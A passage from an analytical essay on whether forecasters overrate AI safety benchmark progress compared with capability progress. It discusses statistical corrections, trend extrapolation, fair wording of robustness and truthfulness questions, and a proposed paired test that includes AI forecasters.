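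But Suleyman was selling a chatbot, and *solved* is a hard standard to meet. The Metaculus crowd was too hopeful about hallucinations but too cautious about factual accuracy, and most researchers in the AI Impacts survey doubted that users in 2028 would be able to find out why an AI system made its choices. Together, those answers don't look like wishful thinking. Nobody seems to have measured how much forecasters wanted a safety result and checked whether this raised their forecasts.

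### Which explanations need a bias about safety?

Only wishful thinking requires forecasters to treat safety itself differently.

| Explanation | Could make capability forecasts too low | Could make safety forecasts too high | Needs a bias about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Yes, from a low start | Yes, from a high start | No |
| Contested best | Hardly | Yes, if forecasters overlook new attacks | No |
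| Shared inputs | Yes, if forecasters underrate new models | Only if they expect gains to carry over | No |
| Effort and incentives | Yes, if they underrate the effort | Yes, if they overrate the effort | Not necessarily |
| Anchoring on the current score | Yes | No | No |
| Anchoring on the usual pace | Yes, for fast benchmarks | Yes, for slow benchmarks | No |
| Narrow ranges | No | No | No |
| Wishful thinking about safety | No | Yes | Yes |

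The contest's results are easy to explain without that bias. Suppose the crowd expected moderate progress on every benchmark. A much better language model then raised MATH and MMLU scores far beyond the forecasts. That model did not improve robust accuracy, and a stronger attack disqualified the one defense that would have beaten the forecast. In this account, shared inputs explain most of the capability errors. On the safety side, an assumption of ordinary progress explains why the crowd expected the record to rise, and the vulnerability of claimed records to new attacks explains why it did not.

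Researchers have measured several parts of this account, such as how little robustness improves with more computing power and how far attacks can lower a score. But the crowd's reasoning is still a guess, because Hypermind's question pages contain very little of it. A forecaster who wanted robustness to improve and one who expected every benchmark to gain a few points could both have entered 70.4%.

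## How to correct for the gap and test whether it is real

A forecaster can correct for past errors without knowing what caused them, but she has to judge how much of each error will recur. She may repeat last year's error if she ignores it, but if she subtracts all of it from this year's forecast, she treats it all as bias, when some of it was probably noise.

### How far to move a forecast

Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which means counting only part of an observed error as bias. Suppose that biases on different kinds of benchmark follow a normal distribution centered on 0 with standard deviation τ, and that each result also contains normal noise with standard deviation σ. After *n* independent errors with an average of *e*, the best estimate of the bias is

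*e* × *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²).

For example, if τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, both in log-odds, the fraction of an error that counts as bias is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or about 26%. The contest's single robustness error was −0.18, so the estimated bias is about −0.05. If the same crowd forecast 70.4% again, the corrected forecast would be about 69.4%. Subtracting the whole error would lower the forecast to 66.6%.

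More errors of the same average size would justify a larger correction.

| Independent errors averaging −0.18 | Share counted as bias | Estimated bias | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | −0.05 | 69.4% |
| 3 | 52% | −0.09 | 68.4% |
| 10 | 78% | −0.14 | 67.4% |
| 30 | 92% | −0.16 | 66.9% |

With only one error, the corrected forecast depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If τ were 0.6, it would be 68.1%. Someone who already believed that forecasters overrate safety by about 0.3 would center the distribution on −0.3 and get 64.5%. The record was already 66.6% in 2021, so she would be predicting a drop in the record, which rarely happens.

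The same method gives a correction for capability forecasts that can be tested on later results. The contest's three capability errors averaged +0.83, which shrinks to +0.43 if they were independent. Adding 0.43 to the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025, as reported by Epoch AI, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The average absolute error would have barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.53. A correction learned from one group can fail on another, so the contest's own forecasters might still have benefited from it even though the survey's respondents, a different group, barely would have.

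### Starting from a trend

Extending the past trend is hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat it. Drawing the trend line in log-odds also keeps the forecast from going above 100%.

Some evidence suggests that log-odds are also a good scale for comparing tests of different difficulty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A difference of 1 in log-odds between two models on MMLU corresponded to a difference of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, while a difference of 1 percentage point corresponded to 1.31 points. Six models are too few to settle the matter, and the plausible range for the log-odds figure was 0.79 to 1.16.

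Tests of trend forecasts have given mixed results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-curves to older models' scores and used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with up to ten times as much computing power. The average error on large collections of tasks was 6 percentage points. Single tasks were less predictable, and the method needed some existing progress, so it would have been little help with MATH in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an S-curve fitted to the first 80,000 steps of a model's training overestimated its score at 1.4 million steps by about 11 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

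In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They extended the trend in leading models' general ability, measured by how often people preferred the models' answers, and then used an S-curve to convert ability into a benchmark score. On past data, the typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

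Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The AI Digest survey's medians were 88% and 62%, and the results at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. The trend method missed in the same direction as the survey on both benchmarks, but by slightly less. It did much worse than the survey on RE-Bench, where it forecast 0.73, the survey forecast 1.1, and the result was 1.13. But the trend forecast there assumed a simple agent that nobody had tuned for the test.

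A log-odds line doesn't always forecast better than a straight one. For MATH in June 2023, Steinhardt's straight line gave 85.1% and a log-odds line through the same two scores gives about 88%, but the result was 69.6%. The choice of scale mattered less there than the assumption that scores would keep rising as fast as they had with Minerva. For MMLU in the same month, a straight line through GPT-3's score from 2020 and Chinchilla's from 2022 gives 85%, a log-odds line gives 81%, and the result was 86.4%.

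### Adjusting the trend

A forecaster also needs past cases to judge how much a trend usually slows or speeds up. She should choose them by whether the score rises with general capability, whether new attacks can lower it, and how much money goes into raising it. A category like "AI progress" is too broad, because Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy found that the Metaculus crowd underpredicted benchmark results but overpredicted computing power and paper counts.

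In June 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.7%. The record had risen by an average of 0.11 in log-odds a year over the previous three years, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted 75.8% for June 2025. If she had instead used MMLU's gain of 0.74 in log-odds during the contest's first year, she would have predicted 85.5%. In June 2025 the record was still 73.7%.

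For a robustness record, a forecaster can forecast the defense and the attack separately. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-two chance that somebody will claim a record three points higher within a year, and a one-in-three chance that a stronger attack will then cancel the gain. The record then has a one-in-three chance of rising and a two-in-three chance of staying the same. Her mean forecast is a gain of one point, and her median is no change. If she considered only defenses, her mean forecast would be a gain of 1.5 points. She should also allow a small chance that an attack lowers the current record holder's score.

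Forecasters whose ranges have missed more results than expected should also widen them. Three of the six results that the Hypermind crowd forecast for 2022 and 2023 fell outside its 90% ranges. If the results were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss at least three of six only about 1.6% of the time, though these weren't quite independent. But the AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges contained 81% of benchmark results, so widening them would have made them less useful.

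Another remedy is to list the ways a score could improve and estimate the gain from each. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* does this for MATH. His research group spent an hour on the exercise and suggested, among other things:

- a better way to choose among a model's many attempts at a problem (8 points, perhaps up to 25)
- more training on mathematical text (about 5 points)
- a better balance between the model's size and its training data (4 points)
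- better step-by-step reasoning (3 to 5 points)

Steinhardt expected a gain of about 21 points if a large company seriously tried, close to the actual gain of 19.3. On MMLU, his list of improvements was too short. Combining the strengths of two existing models and adding the other improvements he listed gave 79.2%, more than seven points below the result. He raised his forecast to 82% because the past trend pointed higher. An entry for "other", sized by how much earlier lists left out, would also have raised it. On a safety benchmark, the list also needs entries for things that could lower the score, such as a new attack or a correction to the scoring.

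### Writing safety questions that resolve fairly

A poorly worded safety question can make a forecast too high or too low, whatever the forecaster believes. Costa treats a score as depending on the model, benchmark version, testing procedure, computing budget, judge and date together. A question that leaves any of these unspecified has several possible answers.

The attack budget matters most for robustness. On CIFAR-10, it is a limit on changes to each pixel. For a language model, the question should state how many attempts attackers get, how much time or money they may spend, and whether they know how the defense works. The number of attempts matters because a model that resists nearly all individual attempts may still fail against most attackers who make a hundred.

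Attackers also need time, so a question could record a provisional score on the deadline and settle a year later, counting any attack within the budget that researchers have found by then. The contest's robustness result would have been above the crowd's forecast if not for one later attack. Forecasters need to know about the extra year beforehand, or the delay would lower safety scores in a way they hadn't allowed for and could create the gap the question is meant to measure. Capability scores need a comparable audit, such as a check for test questions that leaked into the training data.

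Truthfulness questions must prevent a model from scoring well by refusing to answer. One solution is to give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and to subtract *k* points for a wrong answer. The question has to state *k* because it can change which system scores higher. The Manifold trader's preferred system, which is right 80% of the time and wrong 0.1%, beats one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1% only if *k* is more than about 21. Requiring a minimum share of correct answers would also work. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse.

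The question should also name the version of the benchmark. METR revised its time horizon test in 2026, and Costa compared seven models measured on both versions. On average, when one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A forecast based on the old version could therefore be wrong on the new one even if the forecaster judged the models correctly. If a version goes out of use before the deadline, the organizers can pay for a run of the old test or annul the question, as long as they say in advance which they will do.

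Companies often don't publish safety results, so a named organization with no forecast of its own should run the test. On the MATH question, Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of doubtful cases, which he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

### A paired test

To find out whether the asymmetry is real, organizers could ask the same forecasters about pairs of benchmarks, one for capability and one for safety. The two benchmarks in each pair would have similar starting scores, and their forecasts would resolve on the same date. This would remove two of the main problems with the existing record: different people made many of the forecasts, and the benchmarks had different amounts of room to improve.

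Pairs alone couldn't show if people overrate safety or if their errors depend on whether a score rises with capability. Separating these explanations requires both safety and capability benchmarks, with some in each group that rise with capability and some that don't. The safety benchmarks might include truthfulness, which tends to rise with capability, and resistance to altered images, which doesn't. The capability benchmarks would include science exams and a skill that doesn't improve as language models get better. If people overrate safety, scores on both kinds of safety benchmark should be lower relative to forecasts than scores on the matching kinds of capability benchmark.

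Outcome percentiles are convenient because a calibrated forecaster's percentiles are evenly distributed, so their variance is known in advance. Written as fractions, they have a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so their variance is 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12. With *n* independent questions of each kind, the difference between the two average percentiles has variance 1/(12*n*) + 1/(12*n*) = 1/(6*n*).

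To detect a true difference *d* with 80% power, meaning in four tests out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors. That figure is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² / (6*d*²) ≈ 1.31 / *d*².

| True difference (percentile points) | Questions needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 10 | 131 |
| 20 | 33 |
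| 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 6 |

If forecasters' ranges reflect noise of 0.5 in log-odds, a difference of 20 points corresponds to a bias of about +0.18 on capability and −0.18 on safety, a gap of about 0.36. A difference of 50 points corresponds to a gap of about 0.95, close to the 1.0 in the 2021 contest. If that gap were typical, a small study would detect it. The contest had three capability questions and one safety question, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 93 points.

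The formula is only a rough guide for six questions, because averages of so few percentiles vary irregularly. It also assumes that forecasters chose their ranges well. If they were so overconfident that every result fell at an extreme end of their distributions, the variance could be three times as large, and detecting a 20-point difference would take about 98 questions of each kind. Pairing questions reduces the number needed if the errors within a pair are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 and well-chosen ranges, 23 pairs would be enough to detect the same difference.

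Independence is harder to get, because one new language model can raise many records at once. If the 33 capability questions form 11 groups of three, with a different model release affecting each group and a correlation of 0.6 between questions in the same group, they carry about as much information as 15 independent questions. Safety questions have the same problem when one company's new safeguards change several scores at once.

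Costa found a similar concentration in the evidence people use to forecast AI, with METR's time horizon program supplying 52 of the 71 measurements in his sample. Organizers can reduce the problem by spreading deadlines over several years, choosing benchmarks from different fields, and treating each release, rather than each benchmark, as the unit of analysis. Finding 33 independent safety results would probably take years, so the first useful study may be able to rule out only a very large gap.

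### Whether AI forecasters share the bias

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, and the best are now about as accurate as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, although the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024.

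No published test seems to have compared AI forecasters' errors on capability and safety benchmarks. Metaculus split its spring 2026 results by question format, not subject. It also tells its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time", which would lower their forecasts on both kinds of benchmark.

In the closest test, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would appear (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*). All six tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

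Part of that lateness could arise because Wu and colleagues scored dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2029. The best single guess is 2027, but a collection that ends in early 2026 will include the advance only if it came early, so the guess will look late. One further question avoided this problem. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. People have often erred in the same direction on capability, but this is only one question.

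AI forecasters can also be too optimistic. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models overestimated the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A forecaster with that bias would overestimate both the chance that developers will solve jailbreaks by a certain date and the chance that AI will win a mathematics prize.

Agreement between people and AI would be weak evidence in any case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can copy human forecasts, which they may have read during training or may find in a search. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, and a paired test should do the same. Asking old models about past benchmarks would be quicker than waiting for new results, but Paleka and colleagues found that search tools restricted to earlier dates still return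 later information, and that models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff. Even a thousand AI forecasts of one benchmark would have only one result to be scored against.

AI forecasters are better suited to an experiment that doesn't require the actual benchmark results. Researchers could show them a test of whether a model ignores instructions hidden in an email, along with past scores on the test. They would describe the test as a measure of product reliability half the time and as a measure of safety the other half. The task and the scores would be identical, so higher forecasts under the safety description would be evidence of wishful thinking. The same experiment would work on people, who, unlike AI forecasters, have hopes about the results.
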